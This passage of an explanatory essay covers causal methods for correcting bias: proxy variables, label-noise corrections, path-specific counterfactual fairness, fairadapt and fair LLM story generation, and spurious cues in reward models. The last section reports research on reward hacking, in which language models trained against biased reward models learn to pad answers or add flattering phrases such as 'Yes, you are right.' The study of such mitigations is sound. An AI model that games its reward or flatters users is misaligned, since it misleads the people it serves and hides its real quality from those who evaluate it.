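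The method also needs a condition called completeness. If U is the unmeasured confounder, V the treatment-inducing proxy, and x and c the values of the treatment and the common causes, it states that

if E[g(U) | V, x, c] = 0 for every value of V, then g(U) = 0,

for any function g. In other words, no variation in the confounder may be invisible to the proxy. For variables with a limited number of categories, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the confounder. A yes-or-no question about smoking, for instance, can't stand in for a confounder that distinguishes light, heavy and non-smokers.

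Because U is unobserved, data cannot confirm this version of completeness. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) notes that distributions that violate a completeness condition can come arbitrarily close to ones that satisfy it. For continuous variables, small sampling errors can also produce large errors in the result. When completeness is doubtful, *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) offers bounds on the effect instead of a single value. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) deals with the separate problem that some proposed treatment-inducing proxies may be invalid.

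Tang and Wang (2026), in *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, try to avoid the sorting by training neural networks to construct the proxies from a patient's recorded variables. On a standard benchmark, their method reduced the error in estimated individual effects by about a fifth compared with the best alternative. They acknowledge that their training objectives cannot verify that the proxies are valid. One objective penalises any association between the treatment-inducing proxy and the outcome, but a valid proxy would normally be associated with the outcome through the confounder.

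### Training on wrong labels

The same matrix can correct for errors in a classifier's training labels, which may come from hurried crowd workers, incomplete medical files or human preference judgements. Suppose a model is trained to predict the condition from a patient's other data, using the quick test's results as labels. For a patient whose true probability of having the condition is 45%, the probability of a positive label is 0.9 × 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 51.5%. A model that has learned the label probabilities perfectly will therefore classify this patient as more likely than not to have the condition.

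*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two corrections. Both change the loss, a measure of how badly a prediction fits a label, which training is meant to reduce.

The backward correction multiplies the loss by the inverse of the error matrix. Let ℓ₁ be the loss if the true label is positive and ℓ₀ the loss if it is negative. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the corrected losses are

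recorded positive: (0.8 ℓ₁ − 0.1 ℓ₀) / 0.7  
recorded negative: (0.9 ℓ₀ − 0.2 ℓ₁) / 0.7.

For a patient who has the condition, the first applies 90% of the time and the second 10%, and their weighted average equals ℓ₁. On average, training on wrong labels therefore has the same objective as training on correct ones.

The forward correction leaves the labels unchanged and applies the error rates to the predictions. If the model gives a patient a 45% chance of having the condition, training compares the label with 51.5%, the chance that the patient is labelled as having it. This method avoids inverting the matrix, and it worked better than the backward correction in the experiments by Patrini and colleagues.

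Both corrections need the error rates. Patrini and colleagues estimate them from "perfect examples", cases that certainly belong to one class. If a model trained on the uncorrected labels predicts a positive label with 90% probability for a patient who certainly has the condition, then ε is 10%. Such cases are hard to find without knowing the true labels, and the researchers identify this step as the main obstacle to near-perfect results. They also assume that errors depend only on the true class. A test that misses mild cases more often than severe ones would violate this assumption.

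### Errors that differ by group

Label errors often depend on the group a person belongs to. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives the example of US drug offences. People of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, but some states have sent black men to prison on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate of white men. A model trained on prison records would learn that difference as if it were a difference in behaviour.

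A common remedy for unequal treatment is to require a classifier to find the same share of positive cases in every group, which is called having equal true positive rates. Wang and colleagues show how this can backfire when labels are wrong. In one example, half of the people in each of two groups are truly positive. Group A's labels are correct, but 70% of group B's negatives are labelled positive. Measured against these labels, a perfect classifier finds 100% of A's positives and only 59% of B's, so it looks unfair to B. The best classifier that equalises the measured rates finds half of the positives in each group, and it makes mistakes in group A that the perfect classifier does not.

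In a second example, a quarter of B's labels are wrong. A classifier finds two-thirds of B's true positives and half of A's, but it appears fair because it finds half of the recorded positives in both groups.

Wang and colleagues apply the error-matrix correction to both the loss and the fairness requirement, using separate error rates for each group. This improved accuracy and fairness in their experiments.

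### Noisy labels and wrong targets

Some labels accurately record something other than the outcome of interest. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted health-care costs. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

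Suppose that each chronic illness adds $1,000 a year to the cost of a patient in one group and $800 in another, because the second group has less access to care. If a programme admits everyone with predicted costs of at least $4,000, patients in the first group need four illnesses to qualify and patients in the second need five. This happens even if the cost records contain no errors and the predictions are perfect, so correcting the records would not fix the problem, and testing how well the model predicts cost would not reveal it.

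An analyst could treat cost as a noisy measure of illness, with errors that differ by group. Estimating those errors would require a sample with direct measurements of illness. Anyone who has enough of those measurements can train the model to predict illness instead of cost.

### Reporting bias

Official statistics depend on both what happened and how well someone reported it. A county with few staff may record less storm damage than a better-staffed county that suffered the same amount. In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) try to measure such biases with proxies that the reporting process can't affect, such as satellite images of flooded land.

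In their causal graph, a county's circumstances affect both the physical severity of a disaster and whether reporting is biased. The proxies depend only on severity, while the reported loss depends on both. Their model of the error is

reported loss = true loss + αA,

where A is 1 if reporting is biased and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bias. One neural network estimates severity from the proxies, and a second estimates A from whatever in the reported loss severity does not explain. The method then matches each county that appears biased with unbiased counties of similar severity and averages the differences to estimate α.

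Besides the independence of the proxies, this requires that the bias be the same size wherever it occurs, that it never be negative, and that counties with and without biased reporting overlap in severity. For the real disaster data, the researchers drop the assumptions about the bias's size and sign, but they say the application still relies on a monotonicity assumption.

They tested the method by adding known biases to data from two randomised trials, one of health insurance and one of job training. These are the ranges of the estimates across four versions of their model, in standard deviations of the outcome:

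| True bias | Insurance trial | Job-training trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 to 7.8 | 6.5 to 7.6 |

The method overestimated the smallest bias by at least half and underestimated the larger ones. Even the smallest bias was large by most standards, so the tests give little evidence of how the method would handle the modest distortions common in official statistics.

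Vishnubhatla and colleagues also applied it to US county records of property damage from 2016 to 2023. Nobody knows the true losses, so the results can't be checked directly. The paper's text ranks floods as the hazard with the most reporting bias, but a figure caption ranks wildfires first. Each county's estimate is the absolute difference between its reported losses and those of matched counties. Random variation alone would make such differences positive on average, so they can't by themselves show that a county's reports are biased, or in which direction.

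## Removing the effect of a protected attribute along chosen paths

A decision can be unfair even when it is based on accurate records and a representative sample. A lender's data may correctly show that one group has more debt and defaults more often, and a model trained on that data may predict well, but the law may still restrict how far group membership can influence who gets a loan. In this case, the bias mechanism is a set of paths in the causal graph that lead from a protected attribute, such as race or sex, to the prediction. Removing the bias means working out what the prediction would be if the attribute had no influence along those paths.

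### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs, the obvious remedy, can create unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. An insurer that sets prices by car colour will overcharge them.

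A linear version shows how large the error can be. Let X be 1 for members of that race, who make up half of all drivers, and 0 for everyone else. Let U be aggressiveness, with variance 1, C the preference for red cars and Y the accident rate:

C = X + U  
Y = U

A regression of Y on C alone predicts 0.8C, which averages 0.8 higher for members of the race, although their accident rate is the same. A regression on both C and X predicts C − X, which equals U, so the difference disappears. The insurer has to know a driver's race to subtract its influence on car colour.

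A correction that takes race as an input could conflict with the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, even if its purpose is to cancel the influence of race. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) describes this doctrine as prohibiting the use of the protected attribute in the decision process.

Proxies for protected attributes are common. In *Capuchin*, Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) note that zip codes tend to predict race because of past segregation, and that keywords in a CV can reveal gender. They also report that Amazon used ten years of its own recruiting data to build a system for scoring job applicants, and found that it favoured men. The company edited the system to ignore gender, but had no guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways, and abandoned it in 2017.

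Including the attribute worked for the insurer only because race had no effect on accidents. If the attribute does affect the outcome, for example because of past discrimination, a regression on all the variables will reproduce that effect.

### Computing a counterfactual

Suppose that a loan officer gives each applicant a risk score. X is 1 for members of a disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, W is the applicant's debt relative to a typical amount, and Y is the score:

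W = X + U_W  
Y = 2X + 3W + U_Y

The noise terms average zero and are independent of X. An applicant from the disadvantaged group has W = 2 and Y = 9. Her score had she belonged to the other group is a counterfactual, and computing it takes three steps:

1. Infer her noise terms from what is known about her. Here U_W = 2 − 1 = 1, and U_Y = 9 − 2 − 6 = 1.
2. Change the attribute. Set X to 0 and keep the noise terms.
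3. Recompute everything that X affects. Her debt becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and her score becomes 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.

The noise terms stay the same because they represent everything about the applicant that her group did not cause. If the data do not determine them exactly, the first step gives a probability distribution for them, and the last step gives a distribution of scores.

Kusner and colleagues use this calculation to define fairness. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every other value x′ of the attribute,

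P(Ŷ_x = y | X = x, W = w) = P(Ŷ_x′ = y | X = x, W = w) for all y,

where Ŷ_x is the prediction the person would get if X were x. In words, changing the attribute and everything it affects must leave the distribution of the person's prediction the same. The simplest way to guarantee this is to predict only from variables that the attribute does not affect, including inferred noise terms. In the lending example, the prediction 3(W − X) qualifies, because W − X is U_W.

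A weaker rule would require only that the average prediction be the same under do(X = 0) and do(X = 1). Kusner and colleagues consider this insufficient because a system could satisfy it while discriminating strongly against half of the individuals and in favour of the other half.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tested its method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, and the paper assumed that race and sex affect all three. One fair model used the part of the exam scores and earlier grades that race and sex did not predict. The other inferred a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and predicted first-year grades from it.

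| Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Scores, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Scores only | 0.894 |
| Scores minus the part predicted by race and sex | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% higher than those of the model with all the inputs. Some increase is expected, because a fair prediction should differ from first-year grades if those grades are biased. When the researchers switched the race of simulated students, the predictions of both ordinary models shifted. But the simulation used the researchers' assumed causal model, so it could not test whether that model was right.

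### Splitting a gap into three effects

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the attribute. Removing only some of them requires measuring them separately. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide the gap between two groups into three parts:

- The direct effect follows the arrow X → Y.
- The indirect effect passes through mediators, as in X → W → Y.
- The spurious effect comes from paths such as X ← Z → Y, where Z is a common cause.

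Let x₀ be the baseline group and x₁ the other. Y with the subscripts x₁ and W_x₀ means the value Y would take if X were x₁ but the mediator had the value it would have under x₀. The three effects are

DE = E[Y_{x₁, W_x₀} | x₀] − E[Y_x₀ | x₀]  
IE = E[Y_{x₁, W_x₀} | x₀] − E[Y_x₁ | x₀]  
SE = E[Y_x₁ | x₀] − E[Y_x₁ | x₁],

and the observed gap is

E[Y | x₁] − E[Y | x₀] = DE − IE − SE.

IE and SE have minus signs because they measure changes from x₁ to x₀, while DE measures a change from x₀ to x₁. The terms that appear twice cancel, leaving the observed gap.

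In the lending example, the average score is 0 in the baseline group and 2 + 3 = 5 in the disadvantaged group, so the gap is 5. If X were 1 but debt stayed as it would be with X = 0, the average score would be 2. The direct effect is 2 − 0 = 2, and the reverse indirect effect is 2 − 5 = −3. The spurious effect is zero because nothing affects both X and Y. Subtracting the reverse indirect and spurious effects from the direct effect gives the gap, 2 − (−3) − 0 = 5.

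In this linear example, one could measure both effects in the same direction and add them. That fails when the attribute and the mediator interact. Suppose W = X and Y = XW, so the officer penalises debt only in the disadvantaged group. The gap is 1. Changing X along the direct path alone has no effect because debt is then zero, and changing debt alone has no effect because the officer ignores it. The two effects therefore add up to 0. The reverse indirect effect is 0 − 1 = −1, and subtracting it from the direct effect gives 0 − (−1) = 1. This convention makes the parts add up to the gap by counting the whole interaction as indirect.

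Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a formula for estimating all these averages from data. If Z contains the covariates that the attribute does not affect, then

E[Y_{x, W_x′} | x″] = Σ_{z,w} E[Y | x, z, w] P(w | x′, z) P(z | x″).

The formula lets X take a different value on each kind of path: x on direct paths, x′ on indirect paths and x″ on spurious paths. It requires, for instance, a graph in which no unmeasured variable affects both the mediators and the outcome.

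The spurious effect can account for the whole gap. In an example by Zhang and Bareinboim, a company hires only applicants with higher education. In that society, education reduces religious participation, so hiring rates differ by religion. A rejected applicant sues, and an expert witness calculates the total, direct and indirect effects of religion on hiring. All three are zero because religion does not influence the company's decisions, so the gap is entirely spurious.

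### Which paths may stay

If the lender removes only the direct effect, by scoring everyone as 3W, the gap falls from 5 to 3. A gap remains because members of the disadvantaged group still have one more unit of debt on average. Retraining the model without X would remove only part of the direct effect. If the groups are equally large and U_W has variance 1, a regression of Y on W alone gives 3.4W and a gap of 3.4. The extra 0.4 is the part of the direct effect that remains, because debt is a proxy for group membership.

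Whether the remaining gap of 3 is a bias depends on whether the lender may consider debt. Under the legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking rule that harms a protected group can count as discrimination, but the law may allow the rule if the business needs it, an exception called business necessity. Applying this exception to a causal graph means making a normative choice about which paths may stay. Plečko and Bareinboim add that the target is the distribution of data in a fair world, whereas the available data come from the actual one.

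The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Salimi and colleagues report that the university admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Women tended to apply to departments that admitted a smaller share of their applicants, and within departments there was a slight bias in women's favour. Someone who thinks applicants chose their departments freely would keep the path gender → department → admission, but someone who thinks discrimination had pushed women away from some departments might remove it.

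A variable can be acceptable to use in one decision but not in another. In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) suggest that physical strength may be a fair criterion when hiring for a physical job, but perhaps not when recruiting students for an athletics programme. A single decision can also involve both acceptable and unacceptable paths from the protected attribute. In a loan example from Zhang, Wu and Wu's *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, race affects lending through income, which a lender can justify using, and through zip code, which it cannot.

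A permitted path should also keep its original strength. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026) make this a separate requirement in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*. X has no direct effect on the score 3.4W, but the score fails their test because it weights debt by 3.4 instead of the true 3. They measure effects with derivatives, which suits attributes with many values, such as age. Sometimes no predictor can both completely remove the forbidden effects and reproduce the permitted ones, so their algorithm lets the user trade one aim against the other.

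### Rebuilding the data in causal order

Plečko and Meinshausen's method, available as the software package fairadapt, changes the data instead of the learning algorithm. The user supplies a causal graph, a baseline value of the attribute and a list of resolving variables, which may keep the attribute's influence. The method then works as follows:

1. Set the attribute to its baseline value for everyone.
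2. Leave the resolving variables unchanged.
3. Go through the other variables that the attribute affects in causal order, so that each variable comes after its causes.
4. For each person, find the rank of the variable's value among people with the same values of its causes.
5. Replace the value with the one at the same rank among people who have the baseline attribute and the person's adapted values of the other causes.

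Any model can then learn from the adapted data. The outcome is also adapted, because the attribute affects it too. New applicants' data go through the same steps before the model makes a prediction.

In one example, gender affects education and salary, and a bank uses both to predict whether a borrower will repay. Suppose a woman has 14 years of education, more than 60% of women have. If a man at the same rank among men has 15 years, her adapted education is 15 years. She earns $40,000, more than 70% of women with 14 years of education. Her adapted salary is what a man at the same rank among men with 15 years of education earns, say $52,000. If education were a resolving variable, it would stay at 14 years, and her adapted salary would be based on men with 14 years of education, say $49,000.

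The method assumes that a woman who ranks above 60% of women would have ranked above 60% of men had she been a man. No data can confirm this. If it is wrong, the adapted values are not the true counterfactuals of individuals, but without resolving variables, predictions will still have the same distribution for men and women. This result assumes that the graph is right, that nothing in it causes the attribute, and that no two variables share an unmeasured cause.

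In a linear model, we can remove the bias by subtracting a constant calculated from the model's equations. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, shows that the fair prediction for someone outside the baseline group is the ordinary prediction minus the effect along the unfair paths. For the applicant with W = 2, the ordinary prediction is 2 + 6 = 8. Subtracting 2 removes the direct effect, and subtracting 5 removes both effects.

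The subtraction fails if the equations have the wrong form. If group membership raises debt more for older people and the model omits this, the inferred noise terms will include the difference and still depend on the group. Chiappa's version for complex models infers the noise terms with neural networks, which are trained to limit the terms' dependence on the attribute.

Capuchin, a system built by Salimi and colleagues, does not require a causal graph. The user only lists the admissible variables, which are those through which the protected attribute is allowed to influence the outcome. The system then adds and deletes rows of training data until the data resemble a sample from a fair world. On a standard income dataset, one version of Capuchin removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%.

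### Causally fair text generation

A language model that writes about a person has to invent several related attributes. Given a request for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, employment and salary, it may associate her sex with each of the three. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, present a system that removes chosen effects from such stories without changing the language model:

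1. A language model identifies which attributes the request supplies and which it asks for.
2. A statistical model estimates from real data how the attributes are distributed in the population.
3. The system takes a causal graph from a collection or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which paths may stay, and fairadapt changes the population data accordingly.
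5. The system draws the missing attributes from the adapted data and tells the language model to write a story with exactly those values. It checks the story and asks again if necessary.

Requests do not have to follow the causal order. For example, a user can supply age, education, employment and salary and ask for the person's sex. The system first adapts the population, then draws the sex of someone in the adapted population with those attributes. The researchers prove that if the user has removed all effects of sex on the other attributes, the drawn sex depends only on age. Partly completed profiles are harder to handle because the supplied values may already reflect the effect of sex. If a user supplies a real woman's education and asks for her salary, the system would have to overwrite her education to remove that effect fully.

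The researchers tested four language models: Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B. They took 8,192 records from each of three 2023 US surveys, which cover drug use, health, and employment and income, and another 8,192 from a synthetic population with known equations. The protected attribute was race in the drug and health surveys and sex in the other two datasets. For each dataset they studied a final outcome, such as diabetes or salary, and an intermediate one that can affect it, such as obesity or employment. Qwen3.8-27B then read the stories and recorded the attributes.

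When no effects were removed, the stories reproduced the population's gaps well. For Llama 3-8B, the average error in the total gap for final outcomes was 0.63 percentage points, compared with 4.14 for a plain request. The error was 12.42 points when the prompt gave the correct probabilities and the model was left to choose.

The next table shows, in percentage points, the average size of each effect in the population and in the stories after removal. No paths were exempt from removal. The last row gives the total gap.

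| Removed | Intermediate outcomes: population | Stories | Final outcomes: population | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 5.59 | 0.75 | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect effect | 3.33 | 1.04 | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious effect | 0.76 | 0.09 | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three | 8.65 | 0.64 | 6.56 | 0.54 |

The main comparison tested each of the four models on five combinations of dataset and outcome. With all three effects removed, the 95% confidence interval for the total gap included zero in all 20 cases. Each effect was also small on its own, so large effects were not cancelling each other out. The intervals are based on one set of stories per setting and do not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

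The four models gave similar results partly because the system drew the attribute values for them. The attributes recorded from the stories matched those values at least 98.7% of the time. The experiment therefore mainly shows that fairadapt worked on these data and that the models followed instructions. The models' own associations can still affect the rest of the story. In the researchers' sample story, the system had fixed the sex, age, education, employment status and salary of a woman called Martha, and the model added that she enjoys gardening and works as a library assistant. Okanović and colleagues warn that stereotypes may remain.

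The evidence is weaker when some paths are allowed to remain. In the synthetic population, the researchers allowed sex to affect salary through education. This exemption does not cover the direct effect, but their attempt to remove that effect only reduced it from 6.65 points to 2.25. After they tried to remove the other indirect effects, the total indirect effect was 7.26 points, compared with 6.96 in the population. Some of this indirect effect was permitted, but their measure cannot separate the permitted part from what the method failed to remove.

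The system also needs a credible causal graph and data on the relevant population, which may not exist or may be unrepresentative. The researchers asked language models to propose graphs for twelve cases, five times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reproduced the reference graph exactly in 85% of attempts, and the best open-weight model, Gemma 4-31B, did so in 60%. For the employment survey, Astra always placed type of employer before working hours, while the reference graph had the opposite order. The researchers consider both orders plausible, but a user who lets sex affect salary through working hours would keep different paths depending on the order.

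### When path effects cannot be computed

The effect along some sets of paths cannot be determined from the data, even if every common cause is measured. As Zhang, Wu and Wu describe, this happens when a chosen path passes through a variable that also leads to the outcome along a path that was not chosen. The variable is called a recanting witness, because it would have to respond to the attribute on one path and not on the other.

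Suppose that there are two kinds of training, technical and clerical, and two matching kinds of job. Half of men and half of women have technical training. Whatever their sex, 90% of people have a job that matches their training, and they earn a high salary if and only if it matches. An auditor wants the effect of sex along the path sex → training → job → salary, without the path sex → training → salary. The auditor must therefore ask how many women would earn a high salary if they kept their training but had the job that would have followed from the training they would have received as men. Two models fit the data:

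- Sex makes no difference to anyone's training. The jobs stay the same, 90% still earn a high salary, and the effect is zero.
- Everyone would have had the other kind of training had their sex been different. Only 10% of the jobs would then match the training that people actually have, so the effect is a loss of 80 percentage points.

Even an experiment that could somehow assign people's sex at random would not distinguish these models.

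Okanović and colleagues use a condition that rules out this problem, called backward closure. Let B be the set of variables through which the attribute may exert its influence. B is backward closed if, for every variable in B, it also contains all of that variable's direct causes that the attribute affects. In symbols,

pa(V) ∩ De(X) ⊆ B for every V in B,

where pa(V) are the direct causes of V and De(X) are the variables that X affects. In their example, education affects employment, and both affect salary. A set with only education is backward closed. A set with only employment is not, because education would have to keep the influence of sex on the path through employment and lose it on the direct path to salary. Adding education to the set fixes this, but it also permits more of the gap.

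The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When it does not hold, Okanović and colleagues use fairadapt's assumption that ranks stay the same. In the training example, this means choosing the model in which sex makes no difference to training. Zhang, Wu and Wu instead calculate lower and upper bounds on the effect. They also show that the direct effect is identifiable whenever no variables share unmeasured causes.

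### Whether sex or race can be switched alone

All of these calculations change the protected attribute and keep the rest of the model's equations. The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject this step in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) because it treats sex as a modular cause, meaning a trait that exists on its own and then causes social facts such as the choice of department. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category. If so, sex can't be changed separately from them, and an arrow from sex to department misrepresents how the two are related.

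Kusner and colleagues discussed an older version of this dispute. They treat an intervention on race or sex as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. They also point to experiments that change how employers perceive an applicant's race by randomising the names on job applications.

Such experiments support the direct effect better than the indirect one. They show how an employer treats the same CV under a different name, but not what education the applicant would have had if she had grown up as another race. The objection therefore applies most strongly to counterfactuals about a person's whole life, which counterfactual fairness and fairadapt both use. People who reject those counterfactuals can still ask for fairadapt's weaker guarantee, that predictions have the same distribution in both groups, because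 it can be stated without claiming that sex is a cause. They would have to decide which differences between the groups may remain, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this requires examining what it means in society to belong to the group.

### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2023) that counterfactual fairness, a causal definition, adds little to this requirement. They claim that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. Ricardo Silva, a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, disputes the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is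 Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

The two definitions agree in the lending example, where the prediction 3(W − X) satisfies both. Kusner and colleagues had already proved that parity follows if the observed data determine the noise terms exactly and, given those terms, the other inputs are independent of the attribute.

They differ when those conditions fail. Suppose a lender scores people by age alone, and one group is younger on average because of past migration. Changing a person's group in the model would not change their age, so the score is counterfactually fair, but the groups still have different average scores. This gap comes from the spurious effect, which counterfactual fairness does not restrict.

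Demographic parity can also hold without counterfactual fairness. Suppose a lender scores the baseline group by U_W and the other group by −U_W. If U_W is symmetric around zero, both groups have the same distribution of scores, yet nearly everyone's score would change sign if their group changed. Rosenblatt and Witter recommend preserving the order of individuals within each group, which would rule out this reversal if higher debt should always mean a higher risk score. An auditor can check this order and demographic parity without a causal model, but still needs the model's equations to check that a particular applicant's score would have been the same in the other group.

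## Spurious cues in training data and reward models

Methods that correct for a protected attribute calculate what a prediction would be if that attribute were different. The same approach applies to spurious cues, such as the length of an answer. A model will usually learn to use a cue that correlates with the label, because training only measures how well the model predicts labels.

In the MNLI dataset, for example, a model has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The people who wrote the sentences often used words such as "not" to create a contradiction, so a model can score well by looking for those words.

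A model can give weight to a cue that had no influence on the labels. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a rater whose score depends only on content C, Y = 2C + noise, and a model that is given the exact length L but only an imperfect measure of content, Ĉ = C + error. If C and L have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the error has variance 0.64, the best linear prediction of Y is 1.0Ĉ + 0.6L. Length gets a weight because it carries information about content that Ĉ misses.

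This prediction is right on average for ordinary responses, but padding a response by one standard deviation raises its score by 0.6 without improving the response. The paper corrects this by removing from Y and Ĉ whatever length predicts, then relating what remains of Y to what remains of Ĉ. In the example, the new score is 1.0Ĉ. It accounts for 59% of the variation in 2C, compared with 68% before, so protecting against padding makes the score somewhat less accurate on ordinary responses.

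### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it means for a model to ignore a cue. Let X be the input, Z the cue, and X(z) the input as it would have been had the cue been z and everything else the same. The model's prediction f has this property, called counterfactual invariance, when changing only the cue never changes it:

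f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

If Z is a protected attribute, this is counterfactual fairness.

In one of their examples, a shop predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction. Checking this directly would take both versions of every review, and a dataset contains only one. The researchers therefore look for a condition that ordinary data can check. An invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that the cue does not affect, and the causal graph shows how that part relates to the cue:

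- **Confounding:** Suppose that book reviewers are more cheerful than others and that book buyers also give more helpful votes. The path is text → helpfulness ← product type → tone. Helpfulness is a collider and blocks it, so f(X) must be independent of tone.
- **Selection:** Suppose that both tone and helpfulness affect which reviews enter the dataset. The path is text → helpfulness → S ← tone. The data contain only cases with S = 1, which opens the path, and conditioning on helpfulness blocks it again. So f(X) must be independent of tone among reviews with the same label.
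- **A label that causes the text:** A film critic's rating determines what the review says. The path is text ← rating, with rating linked to the cue. Here too, f(X) must be independent of the cue among reviews with the same label.

The selection result also requires that there is no confounding and that the association is purely spurious. An association is purely spurious if, once the cue is known, the label depends on the text only through the part the cue does not affect.

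An invented example shows what happens if an analyst uses the wrong condition. Half of all reviews are detailed, and a perfectly invariant model predicts "helpful" for exactly those. In the selection case, only detailed reviews are helpful and tone is unrelated to detail. The dataset keeps 90% of reviews that are positive and helpful or negative and unhelpful, and 30% of the rest. In the confounding case, all book reviews are positive and all get helpful votes, while all clothing reviews are negative and get votes only if they are detailed. The table gives the share of reviews that the invariant model predicts to be helpful:

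| Source of the association | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Positive, truly helpful | Negative, truly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 75% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Confounding | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Requiring equal predictions for positive and negative reviews would penalise the invariant model in the selection case, and requiring the same among only the truly helpful reviews would penalise it in the confounding case.

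Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a training penalty. Each penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to compare the model's outputs for different values of the cue. They tested both penalties on Amazon reviews by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the graph made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. On data where the label caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to them than training without a penalty did.

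They also changed the strength of the association after training. In the training data for predicting helpfulness, the label matched the tone in 30% of cases. When it matched in 80% of test cases, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the right penalty did much better, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

A model can meet the condition without being invariant, because invariance must hold for each case and the condition applies only to groups of cases. The method also assumes that the part of the text unaffected by the cue has no other link to the cue. That assumption would fail for the lender that scores people by age, if one group is younger because of past migration.

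### Which influence on a rater is a bias

A reward model scores the responses of a language model. To train one, developers show raters two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(rater prefers response 1) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and r₁ and r₂ are the scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, so whatever the reward model overvalues becomes more common. This is known as reward hacking.

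Length can be associated with a rater's preference in several ways:

- length → preference, if raters take a long answer as a sign of effort
- length → content → quality → preference, if a longer answer has room for a useful explanation
- length ← thoroughness → quality → preference, if careful writers write more

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents rater bias by a direct arrow from the cue to the preference label. For flattery, this arrow means that a rater prefers an answer with "Yes, you are right" to the same answer without it. On this view, only the direct path is a bias. The path through content should stay, for the same reason that a lender may be allowed to consider debt.

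The average lengths in a dataset do not show whether a reward model will favour longer or shorter responses. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used training data in which the preferred examples averaged 623 tokens (word pieces) and the rejected ones 707. A standard reward model trained on this data still gave scores that correlated with length at 0.53 on a separate test. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that standard reward models favoured shorter solutions to maths problems. Neither result measures only the direct arrow from length to score, since length may also be related to quality.

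### An independence penalty

Wang and colleagues apply Veitch's method to reward models. They divide responses into bins by length, or by another cue, and minimise

preference loss + λ × (sum of the discrepancies between the bins' scores),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their graph implies that an invariant score is independent of the cue overall. They also test a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses.

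For the flattery test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then used each reward model to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With the standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses for 92.7% of prompts. The share was 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

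Veitch's theorem predicts this order. The researchers placed the phrase according to the label, so 80% of the responses containing it were the better ones. A perfect reward model would therefore score those responses higher on average, and would incur the unconditional penalty but not the conditional one.

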